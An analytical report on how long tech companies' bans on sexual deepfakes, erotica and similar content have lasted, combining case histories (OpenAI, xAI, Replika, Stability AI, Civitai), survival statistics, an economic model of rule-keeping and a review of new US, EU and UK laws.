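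Keeping children out of ChatGPT's adult mode depended on software that estimates a user's age. OpenAI began rolling out this software on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). By then, the company had missed its December date for launching adult mode and moved the launch to the first quarter of the year. In March, it postponed the launch again without setting a new date. It said it wanted to work on features that mattered to more users, such as the chatbot's intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (quoted in TechCrunch, *OpenAI delays ChatGPT's 'adult mode' again*).

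On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the objections. Members of an advisory board feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees could not see how the work served OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

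OpenAI also faced technical obstacles. Models trained to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain, and when engineers used data that included it, the models also described illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. In internal tests, the age software misjudged the age of about one user in ten. That figure doesn't separate adults mistaken for children, who would be refused, from children mistaken for adults, who would be let in. On a service as large as ChatGPT, even a low rate of the second error would let in many children.

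It is unclear from the reports which objection led OpenAI to stop. The Next Web suggests that it may have been the investors', and the sequence of events is compatible with that, but OpenAI's inability to make the feature work safely was also reason enough. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

OpenAI has not revived its plan to allow erotica. On 6 September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), ChatGPT still restricted erotica and OpenAI had no launch date, and there is no sign of a launch since. The ban therefore survived a public announcement that it would end. OnlyFans did the reverse in 2021, when it announced a ban on explicit content and dropped it before it took effect. In both cases outsiders with money at stake objected beforehand, though the banks wanted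 OnlyFans to be stricter and OpenAI's investors wanted it to keep a strict rule.

### Replika and Stability AI

Other AI developers had changed their minds about sexual content earlier. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed paying users' ability to have erotic conversations with it. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Many users were distraught at the change in a character they had come to regard as a partner. In late March, after about seven weeks of a full ban, the company restored the old version for people who had joined before 1 February, but not for newer customers. The ban concerned adult chat, as OpenAI's plan did, and existing customers got it partly reversed.

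Stability AI, which released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 for anyone to download, has both tightened and loosened its limits on sexual content. For version 2.0, in November 2022, it filtered sexual pictures out of the training data. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and version 2.1, two weeks later, used a looser filter. In July 2025 the company adopted a much stricter written policy, which prohibits sexually explicit content whether or not it shows a real person. As with Civitai's adapters, the company could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

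### Competition as a cause

The evidence that competition influenced xAI is fairly good. Grok trailed ChatGPT, xAI's owner wanted more users, and former employees link the looser controls to that goal. xAI had also set Grok apart from the start by advertising that it would answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected. Virginia makes the same argument more strongly, but as a plaintiff it has an incentive to do so, and it relies heavily on the same press reports.

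Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by the Post, and the app entered the top ten in Apple's store. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. It is unclear how much of this increase came from people who wanted to make sexual pictures, because Musk was also promoting a new model at the time and the scandal had put Grok widely in the news. Download figures also don't show how many people kept using the app.

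Judged by January's figures alone, the decision would have looked like a success. But by June, SpaceX had estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its IPO filing, according to Clubic.

OpenAI competed with xAI for many of the same customers and was tempted by the same growth, yet it kept its ban on erotica, so competition alone is not enough to end such a rule. One explanation is the companies' different market positions. ChatGPT already led the market, so it had relatively little to gain from erotica, while a scandal could drive away the business customers OpenAI was courting. Grok had fewer users to lose. On this view, competition made xAI more lax and OpenAI more cautious, and weaker developers would probably be the first to abandon rules that limit their growth.

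Two companies are too few to test whether market position explains why xAI and OpenAI treated their limits differently, because they also differed in other ways, any of which could explain it. Musk controlled xAI closely and took a personal interest in Grok's output, whereas OpenAI's plan met resistance from several groups that its management had to take seriously. OpenAI was also already being sued over deaths, had a much larger safety staff, and did not own a social network on which its chatbot could post pictures in public.

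The comparison also covers only erotic chat, since OpenAI never proposed letting ChatGPT undress real people. For that kind of image, better evidence comes from how the other large developers behaved after January, when they could all see what had happened to Grok's downloads. David Evan Harris, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that developers were lowering their guardrails against realistic images of real people as they tried to show growth. But in the summer of 2026, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini still refused the kind of request that Grok had granted in public.

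## How long did the bans last when they are counted together?

Fourteen of the bans on synthetic sexual content and similar material have start dates clear enough to compare. Companies have repealed or narrowed five of them, one ended when its site closed, and eight are still in force.

### Fourteen dated bans

Durations run to 5 December 2026, and a plus sign marks a ban that was still in force when the count stopped.

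| Ban | Kind | Adopted | Written duration | First documented lapse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | Deepfakes | 26 Jan 2018 | 8 yr 10 mo + | July 2023 (5 yr 6 mo) | In force |
| Gfycat | Deepfakes | End of Jan 2018 | 5 yr 7 mo + | Mid-2018 (about 6 mo) | Site closed |
| Pornhub | Deepfakes | 6 Feb 2018 | 8 yr 10 mo + | April 2018 (10 weeks) | In force |
| Twitter/X | Deepfakes | 6 Feb 2018 | 8 yr 10 mo + | 2024 (about 6 yr) | In force |
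| Reddit | Deepfakes | 7 Feb 2018 | 8 yr 10 mo + | None known | In force |
| Tumblr | Adult content | 17 Dec 2018 | 3 yr 10 mo | None known | Narrowed |
| Twitter | Political ads | 22 Nov 2019 | 3 yr 9 mo | None known | Repealed |
| YouTube | Election-fraud claims | 9 Dec 2020 | 2 yr 6 mo | None known | Repealed |
| OnlyFans | Adult content | 19 Aug 2021 | 6 days | Never took effect | Withdrawn |
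| Replika | Adult chat | Feb 2023 | 7 weeks | None known | Narrowed |
| Civitai, requests | Real people | Aug 2024 | 2 yr 4 mo + | By Jan 2025 (5 mo) | In force |
| xAI | Deepfakes | 2 Jan 2025 | 1 yr 11 mo + | Jan 2026 (1 yr) | In force |
| Civitai, models | Tools | May 2025 | 1 yr 6 mo + | None known | In force |
| Stability AI | Adult content | July 2025 | 1 yr 4 mo + | None known | In force |

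Tumblr announced its ban on nudity, and Twitter its ban on political advertising, a few weeks before applying them. The table counts both from the date they were applied. It counts the OnlyFans ban from its announcement because that ban never took effect. "None known" means only that the usual accounts of a ban describe no lapse.

The count leaves out several rules whose start dates are unclear: Facebook's and YouTube's limits on nudity, OpenAI's bar on erotica, and Hugging Face's and GitHub's rules against nonconsensual imagery. None of these companies is reported to have dropped its rule, so leaving them out makes bans look shorter-lived than they are.

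### Why the average of the ended bans misleads

The five bans that companies repealed or narrowed lasted about two years on average. That average omits four deepfake bans that have each run for almost nine years. If Reddit repealed its deepfake ban tomorrow, the average would rise to more than three years, so bans would seem to last longer because one more had failed.

If we count the unfinished bans as ending today, the average is a little over four years. This is also too low, because those bans will last longer than they have so far. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* (Dudley, Wickham and Coombs, 2016) explains that they cannot calculate a mean survival time because they do not know when the remaining patients will die.

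The usual solution is an estimate that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It gives S(t), the estimated share of cases that last beyond time t:

S(t) = the product, over every ending time up to t, of (1 − d/n)

Here d is the number of bans that ended at that time, and n is the number still at risk of ending just before it. Each factor is the share of those n bans that lasted past that time. Statisticians call an unfinished case "censored", a term unrelated to censorship. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains that such a case counts in n while it is observed, then drops out of n without adding to d. Reddit's ban therefore counts as surviving for eight years and ten months, and the calculation makes no specific assumption about what happens after that.

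### Written duration

Only a repeal or narrowing counts as an ending here, so Gfycat's ban is censored at the date the site closed.

| Ban ending | Age | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlyFans | 6 days | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.93 |
| Replika | 7 weeks | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.86 |
| YouTube | 2 yr 6 mo | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.75 |
| Twitter, political ads | 3 yr 9 mo | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.64 |
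| Tumblr | 3 yr 10 mo | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.54 |

Twelve bans lasted longer than Replika's, but only eight count at the next step, when YouTube's ended. The other four, two from Civitai and one each from xAI and Stability AI, have not yet been in place as long as YouTube's was. No ban that ended lasted longer than Tumblr's, so the estimate stays at 54% from that point out to eight years and ten months. Because the estimate never falls below half, the median written duration is still unknown.

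Leaving out OnlyFans raises the final Kaplan–Meier figure from 54% to 58%. It raises the plain average of the ended bans much more, from about two years to more than two and a half. The Kaplan–Meier figure changes less because all fourteen bans were still in force just before the OnlyFans ban ended at six days, so that ending lowered the figure by only a fourteenth.

A late ending has a far larger effect. For instance, if X's disputed exception for political satire covers some sexual deepfakes of politicians, the company narrowed its ban after about eight and a half years. Only four bans had been in force that long, so the estimate would drop by a quarter, to 40%. Because the curve would then fall below half, it would have a median, which it currently lacks.

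The standard measure of uncertainty, Greenwood's formula, multiplies S(t) by the square root of the sum of d/(n(n − d)) over the endings. Here it gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 23% to 85%. That range is probably too narrow, because *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* reports that the formula understates uncertainty in small samples. Dudley and colleagues relay advice to stop drawing a small study's curve once fewer than ten patients remain. By that standard, this curve should stop just before two years, which is before YouTube, Twitter or Tumblr changed its ban.

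The estimate also depends more on which bans are pooled than on OnlyFans. Without the two bans on political material, the final estimate is 69%. The difference is even larger when the bans are split by subject. Companies have repealed none of the eight bans on images or models of real people, but they have repealed or narrowed five of the other six, and the sixth, Stability AI's, is only sixteen months old. A single curve through all fourteen describes neither group well, though any split made after seeing the results deserves some suspicion.

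### Enforced duration

A ban now counts as ended at its first documented lapse. This count excludes OnlyFans because its rule never took effect. Including it as a case censored at six days would not change the results, because six days is before the first lapse. Replika is censored at seven weeks with no known lapse, so twelve bans are still at risk when the first lapse occurs.

| First lapse | Age | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
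|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 10 weeks | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.92 |
| Civitai, requests | 5 mo | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.83 |
| Gfycat | About 6 mo | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.75 |
| xAI | 1 yr | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.67 |
| Discord | 5 yr 6 mo | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| X | About 6 yr | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.22 |

By this estimate, a third of the bans had lapsed within a year, and more than three-quarters had lapsed after about six years. Dating xAI's lapse to the complaints of June 2025 would make one step in the estimate come earlier but would not change the estimate after the first year.

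This result can't be right, though, because it conflicts with the figures for written bans. The estimate is that 67% of bans have had no lapse after four years, but only 54% remain in the written rules by then, and no company enforces a rule it has withdrawn. The conflict arises because Tumblr, Twitter, YouTube and Replika are counted as censored from the point when they changed their rules. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that censored cases would have done as well as the rest, which is reasonable for a patient who moves to another city but not for a company that has just abandoned its policy.

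If a repeal or narrowing also counts as the end of enforcement, an estimated 62% of bans were still enforced after one year and 31% after four. The estimate drops to about 10% after X's lapse, when only Reddit remains. The median duration is about three years and nine months. This version is the better guide to how long companies act on their bans.

Even these figures overstate how long the bans lasted, because the table dates each lapse to when somebody documented it. Dudley and colleagues describe a similar bias in CLEOPATRA, a breast cancer trial in which doctors examined tumours every nine weeks. The trial dated each cancer's progression to the scan that revealed it, although the growth had begun earlier, and so overstated how long patients had stayed well. Nobody checks platforms that often, so the bans at X and Discord, each more than five years old at its first documented lapse, could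 have lapsed years before.

### What five unrepealed bans can prove

None of the five deepfake bans of early 2018 has been repealed, but five cases are too few to show that companies almost never repeal such bans.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) treats the equivalent problem of a small drug trial with no bad reactions. Suppose each ban independently has a probability π of repeal over the period. The chance of no repeals among n bans is then (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit on π is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher value would make a record of no repeals too unlikely. This limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 45% for five bans.

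Gfycat's ban was also observed for only five years and seven months. Only four cases cover the full period of almost nine years, which raises the limit to 53%. Lowering it to 10% would take 29 independent bans with no repeals.

The 2018 bans were not independent either. The companies acted within two weeks of each other and under the same press coverage. Their rules have since faced the same public opinion and many of the same laws, so whatever preserved one ban probably helped to preserve the others. If the five bans count as only two independent decisions, the limit is 78%. That limit is the worst case compatible with the record, not a best guess, and five survivals are still more encouraging than five repeals would have been. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no adverse effects. The same caution applies to concluding that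 a ban is permanent because a few bans have survived so far.

### Famous reversals and unnoticed lapses

Most of the ended bans are in the table because they ended. Tumblr's and OnlyFans's reversals were international news, but reporters have little reason to cover a site that banned nudity in 2018 and kept the rule. If the table is missing ten such bans, all from 2018 and still in force, adding them would raise the estimated share surviving on paper from 54% to 76%.

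Some repeals go unnoticed too, especially at small sites. *Federating Governance* (2026) examined the rules of servers on Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of independently run servers, each with its own rules. The Wayback Machine, the main public archive of old web pages, had copies from before October 2022 for only 10 of 100 popular servers. If one of the other 90 dropped a rule before then, there is probably no record of it. At large companies, forgotten bans that lasted seem likely to outnumber forgotten repeals, since users and journalists tend to notice when a well-known site starts allowing something it had banned.

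A clean enforcement record means little unless someone has looked for lapses. *Missing data as data* notes that if 99% of a city's residents report that they have had no burglaries, burglary there must be rare, but the same report from only 10% is much weaker evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients, and for how long. Reddit's ban and Civitai's ban on models have not been systematically tested for lapses, so their records may be unbroken only because lapses went unnoticed.

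Enforced duration also depends on how easy a site is to search. Anyone can search Pornhub from its home page, but much of Discord is inside servers that outsiders have to find and join. That difference may explain part of the gap between ten weeks and five and a half years. Companies seldom publish their own evidence of enforcement. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) reports that most of the large technology companies in that year's Ranking Digital Rights index published no evidence of enforcing their rules on targeted advertising.

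### Larger records of rule changes

A larger and less selective sample would help more than further calculations on fourteen cases. Several organisations have collected platform rules in bulk, but none of their counts measures how long a ban lasts.

In the best-known count, *Big Tech Backslide*, the American advocacy group Free Press (2023) found that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed 17 policies against hate and disinformation in about a year. The report documents a real retreat, but calculating a rate of removal would also require the number of comparable policies that the companies kept. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found in 2023 that most election-misinformation policies at YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Meta had not changed since the 2022 midterms, although enforcement was inconsistent. Both findings can be true, and the number of removals has grown since. Free Press (2024)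 judged that the problem had mostly worsened, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking, starting in the United States.

Decode Democracy's *All Change, No Fix* (2021) counted at least 321 policy changes of all kinds, additions as well as removals, related to disinformation and democracy at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 2021. Facebook made 110 of them, about six a month. Some rules lasted only months, such as Facebook's ban on advertisements for hand sanitiser and virus tests, which it introduced in March 2020 and repealed in August. Histories of content moderation rarely include such emergency rules, and including them would lower the written curve in its first year.

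Only one of these studies measured durations, and it concerned volunteers rather than companies. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) used archived pages to reconstruct the rules of 5,225 Reddit communities from April 2018 to December 2023. A community's set of rules stayed the same for 378 days on average, and gaps in the archive left each start or end date uncertain by about 17 days. A single rule must usually last longer than that, because the count restarts whenever moderators add, drop or reword any rule in the set. Volunteer moderators can also change a rule in minutes, without consulting lawyers or advertisers. Still, the method would work for company policies if their pages were archived often enough.

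Archives now record changes to platforms' rules for recent years. Open Terms Archive saves each version of companies' terms and shows line by line what has changed. Its collections include 141 documents from 48 generative AI services. It also works with the Platform Governance Archive, which began in 2021 with the rules of Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram, according to HIIG's *Platform Governance Archive v2*. The current collection covers 23 services. Daily monitoring can catch changes that a company does not advertise. Twitter made no formal announcement when it stopped enforcing its rule on COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022, but it did put a dated note at the top of the policy page, as The Hill's *Hillicon Valley* reported. Catching a change quickly can also help reverse it. Open Terms Archive's *Impact Statistics* describes a French consumer group that noticed a major online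 service had deleted a mandatory clause, contacted the company within 48 hours, and got the clause restored in under five days.

These archives store documents, so someone would still have to read each version and mark where a particular ban starts, narrows or disappears. Software is not yet reliable at a related task. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort passages from 447 policy documents of 31 large online services into the categories that the European Union uses for moderation decisions. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels. Some of the disagreements may not be model errors, because the categories overlap and a single reader can make mistakes. A stronger model might do better, but a survival study would need much closer agreement, because one misread exception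 can change a ban's recorded lifetime by years.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit each moderation decision to a public database. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that platforms based more than 99.8% of these decisions on their own terms rather than on a law. The database does not include the moderated content, and it records only decisions to restrict something, so it omits images that victims reported and platforms ignored.

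## What kept bans in place, and what ended them?

Companies have tended to keep bans on images or models of real people in their written policies but fail to enforce them, while openly dropping other bans. A rough comparison of what a company loses by keeping a rule and what it risks by breaking it explains much of the difference.

### A condition for keeping a rule

Assume for now that a company cares only about money. A ban costs it the revenue, R, that the banned content would bring in. Ignoring the ban exposes the company to a loss, L, which might be a fine, a boycott or the end of its card payments. It suffers that loss only if somebody exposes the breach, which happens with probability p. The company keeps the rule as long as

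R ≤ p × L

Suppose an image site forgoes revenue of 10 by banning sexual deepfakes. If it ignored the ban, it would have a 0.3 chance of being exposed and losing 40, for an expected loss of 12, so it keeps the ban. A rival then starts allowing deepfakes, which raises the forgone revenue to 15 and makes ignoring the ban more profitable. A payment firm then threatens to cut the site off if it finds deepfakes there, which raises the loss from exposure to 100 and the expected loss to 30. Keeping the ban is again more profitable, even though the rival still allows deepfakes.

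The same calculation helps to explain why written rules outlast their enforcement. A company that finds a rule too burdensome can delete it or quietly stop applying it. Everyone can see a deletion, so the chance of exposure is close to 1. In the original example, the site would lose 40 by deleting the ban and gain only 10. If the site is hard for outsiders to search, the chance that they notice neglect might be only 0.2. The expected loss is then 8, less than the gain of 10, so a site that would never repeal its ban still has reason to stop enforcing it. With lawful nudity, many users would welcome a repeal, so the company loses little by announcing one.

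The condition leaves out a good deal. Some employees care about a rule for its own sake, as OpenAI's staff did when they objected to erotica, and a new owner may not share the old one's convictions. Executives can misjudge the odds, or care more about this month's revenue than next year's lawsuits. Outsiders also can't observe R, p or L, so they could make almost any past decision fit. The condition is more useful for predicting how a change will affect a ban. A higher chance or cost of exposure should strengthen the ban, and more forgone revenue should weaken it.

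### Payment processors and app stores

Payment processors fit this prediction best because they can threaten all of a site's card income, as they did with Civitai, and not just what it earns from the disputed material. When Tensor.Art restricted similar models, 404 Media called processors "the ultimate arbiter" of which content is easy to find online.

However, pressure from banks and card companies is a poor substitute for a rule about consent. OnlyFans blamed its banks for a ban that would have removed consenting adults' work, while the card companies kept serving Pornhub for more than two years after reporters found videos labelled as deepfakes there. The effect of this pressure can also wear off, as it did at OnlyFans after the banks relented and, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), at Pornhub after the risk of fines passed.

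Civitai does not fit the simple condition well. Under that condition, a site that has already lost card payments has less reason to comply. Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 and lost card payments in May anyway, yet it announced its ban on models of real people that same month. It may have hoped to get card payments back, or it may have been more worried about the new AI laws it cited.

App stores have similar power over companies that reach their users through phones, but they have used it unevenly. Apple removed Tumblr in 2018 but left X and Grok in its store in January 2026. If X's size protected it, a large company can expect to lose less than a small one for the same breach, but two cases can't establish that. Regulators have begun to press the stores themselves. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the European Commission has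 sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudifying tools.

### Advertisers, reporters and new owners

The evidence on advertisers' influence is thin and comes mostly from Twitter. A company that depends on advertising has reason to fear a scandal, which may be one reason Facebook and YouTube have kept their limits on nudity. After many large advertisers left Twitter in late 2022, the company had less to lose from another scandal and needed political candidates' money more. That may help explain why it readmitted political advertisements and later ignored reports of nonconsensual nudity, but Elon Musk's views on free speech could explain both equally well.

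Reporters make banned content more likely to be exposed, but usually only the items they find. Press coverage has achieved more when it prompted action by someone who could impose a loss on the platform, as it did with Pornhub's card companies in 2020. According to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026), Dutch authorities took the pornography site Motherless offline in May 2026 after a CNN investigation into sexual abuse material there. The early deepfake bans are a partial exception. Press attention alone got companies to announce them, but announcing a ban is much easier than enforcing one.

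A change of owner preceded the reversals at Tumblr and Twitter, but it doesn't reliably end a ban. Tumblr's new owner still excluded explicit sex because it still had to satisfy app stores and card companies. Musk kept Twitter's ban on sexual deepfakes. YouTube withdrew its election rule, and xAI loosened its controls on Grok, without a change of owner. New owners seem to matter most where a rule depended mainly on the old executives' convictions, as with Twitter's refusal of political advertising.

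### The cost of enforcement and the defenders of banned content

Moderation costs money, so the cost of enforcement can be added to R in the condition. A company can save that money without deleting a rule by neglecting to enforce it, as Gfycat did with its backlog of old videos.

Companies have also neglected work that would have cost little, such as removing the labelled videos on Pornhub or the models that reporters had pointed out to Hugging Face, so expense can't be the whole explanation. In both cases, the more likely reason is that the company expected few consequences for doing nothing, and the people harmed were seldom its customers.

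Companies tend to repeal bans on content that has lawful defenders, and this is still the best guide to which rules they repeal. The main exceptions are Facebook and YouTube, which have kept their limits on nudity despite years of complaints.

When a legislature bans tools, the ban may attract respectable opponents that bans on the images they produce never had. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, arguing that it violated the right to free speech. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thought that the apps and their users deserved to be shunned, but he called the statute "ridiculously overbroad" and expected it to fail. A badly worded statute threatens every developer whose software it describes, and it is harder to amend than a company's own rule.

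### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers cannot easily measure how well platforms keep their promises, because no law requires platforms to count the deepfakes they host. American chemical plants, by contrast, have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so researchers could test the industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care.

The chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989, after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Responsible Care's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A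 board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress each year, no outsider had to check the grades, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox set out two rival predictions about an industry programme that has no penalties. Members might improve through shame, new norms and shared know-how. Or the programme might attract polluting firms that want to hide their poor record (adverse selection), and members might make less effort once they had joined (a form of moral hazard).

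King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Big plants pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so they predicted each plant's emissions from its size, separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus the prediction. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

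Firms that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their previous pace. King and Lenox also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more honestly.

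In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the industry's Responsible Care programme replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, raised the more technical objection that firms chose whether to join, which might have distorted comparisons between members and non-members. If members found it unusually hard to cut pollution, a useful programme could look useless. King and Lenox avoided this problem by comparing each firm with itself, but that comparison relied on the few firms that had joined or left during the period. It also used plants' own reports of changes in output, which were unreliable.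 A plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

To estimate the programme's effect, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for things that would push a firm to join without directly affecting the plant under study. If local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for instance, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but its plant in Louisiana is unchanged. They applied this method to 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no reduction in pollution, relative to a plant's size, that they could credit to membership. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than that of comparable non-members, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that a clean-up at one plant doesn't make clean-ups at its sister plants cheaper,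 which is debatable, but both studies found that members did no better than non-members. Neither study covers the years after 2002, when the association introduced outside certification.

By contrast, King and Lenox cite research that credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nuclear industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the institute could call on the government's nuclear regulator. It twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know what its members are doing.

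The comparison with platforms is imperfect, because Responsible Care was a joint programme with vague goals, while each platform adopted its own ban on something fairly specific. Even so, the idea of informed outsiders helps to explain the platforms' record. Card companies can penalise platforms severely but often learn about a problem from the newspapers, while the researchers and reporters who are better informed can't penalise anyone. Until recently, when the victim was an ordinary person, hardly any outsider had both the information and the power to penalise.

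### The American removal law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gave that role to the FTC. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, real or synthetic, or to threaten to do so. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know about (FTC 2026). The duty covers most sites and apps that host user-posted material, and the penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

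The Act increases both the penalty for ignoring a victim and the chance that a platform will be caught. When Qiwei and colleagues reported 25 nude images to X as nonconsensual in 2024, X risked only bad publicity by leaving them up. If each image now counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for leaving up all 25 would be about $1.3 million. The FTC has also opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that don't respond, so exposing a platform no longer depends on finding an interested reporter.

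How much this matters depends on whether the FTC uses its powers. In May 2026 its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including X, Reddit, Discord and Tumblr's owner, Automattic, to remind them of the deadline. The agency then warned 12 nudifying sites, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported. Even these warnings were about removal, citing the sites' failure to offer people a way to get images taken down. The FTC added that it had not formally decided that the sites had broken the law. In September the agency was still inviting complaints in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December there were no reports of the FTC suing a platform under the Act.

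The authorities have moved faster against individuals and specialised sites. In June the Justice Department seized domains that had published forged sexual images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). On 8 September James Strahler of Ohio became the first person sentenced after a conviction under the Act. He received 15 years, but he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his sentence is weak evidence of what a court would impose for posting a deepfake alone.

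Cole notes that free-speech groups object to the 48-hour limit because people could misuse it to censor lawful material. Platforms do have an incentive to remove almost everything that anyone reports, since they risk a penalty for leaving up a reported image but rarely for removing one they should have kept. Too little is known about how platforms have handled requests since May to tell whether they are doing this.

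### European and British laws against the tools

The American Act deals with images after somebody has posted them. European and British legislators have gone further and restricted the tools.

The European Union's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as an amendment to its AI Act. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, with leading the effort. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits anyone from marketing, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide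 turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU ban on nudification apps also affects general-purpose image generators. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that developers may not offer a system in the EU without adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. xAI's acceptable use policy put the burden on the customer, but the new rule makes the developer responsible for what its model can do.

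On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudifying websites were still available in the EU, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Together the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green politician and herself a target of deepfakes, compared a ban that nobody enforces to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One afternoon is too short to judge a law, but the count gives researchers a baseline. Much of the enforcement will fall to national regulators, and NewsIreland.EU notes that Ireland's AI office, which oversees several of the largest technology companies, is five months old.

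In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 created offences of making or supplying "purported intimate image generators". The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives the police guidance on these offences. Platforms have separate duties under the Online Safety Act. On 9 September the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

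### Whether the voluntary bans delayed the laws

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argue that an industry can head off a law by improving just enough that its critics no longer think it worth the time and money to campaign for one. In data on American toxic emissions, they found that companies cut pollution more where conservation groups had more members, which made stricter regulation a more serious threat. If the voluntary improvement is large enough, they add, everyone may be better off for avoiding the political fight.

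Some of the history of deepfakes fits the theory. The American removal duty began more than eight years after Reddit banned sexual deepfakes. By 2024, as Qiwei and colleagues note, 48 states had laws on nonconsensual intimate imagery, but those laws mostly punished the person who posted an image and did little to get it taken down. Removal was the part of the problem that platforms had publicly promised to handle, and Section 230's liability shield also made it the hardest part to require by law. Free-speech objections would have slowed a removal law even without the platforms' promises, so the delay can't simply be blamed on the bans.

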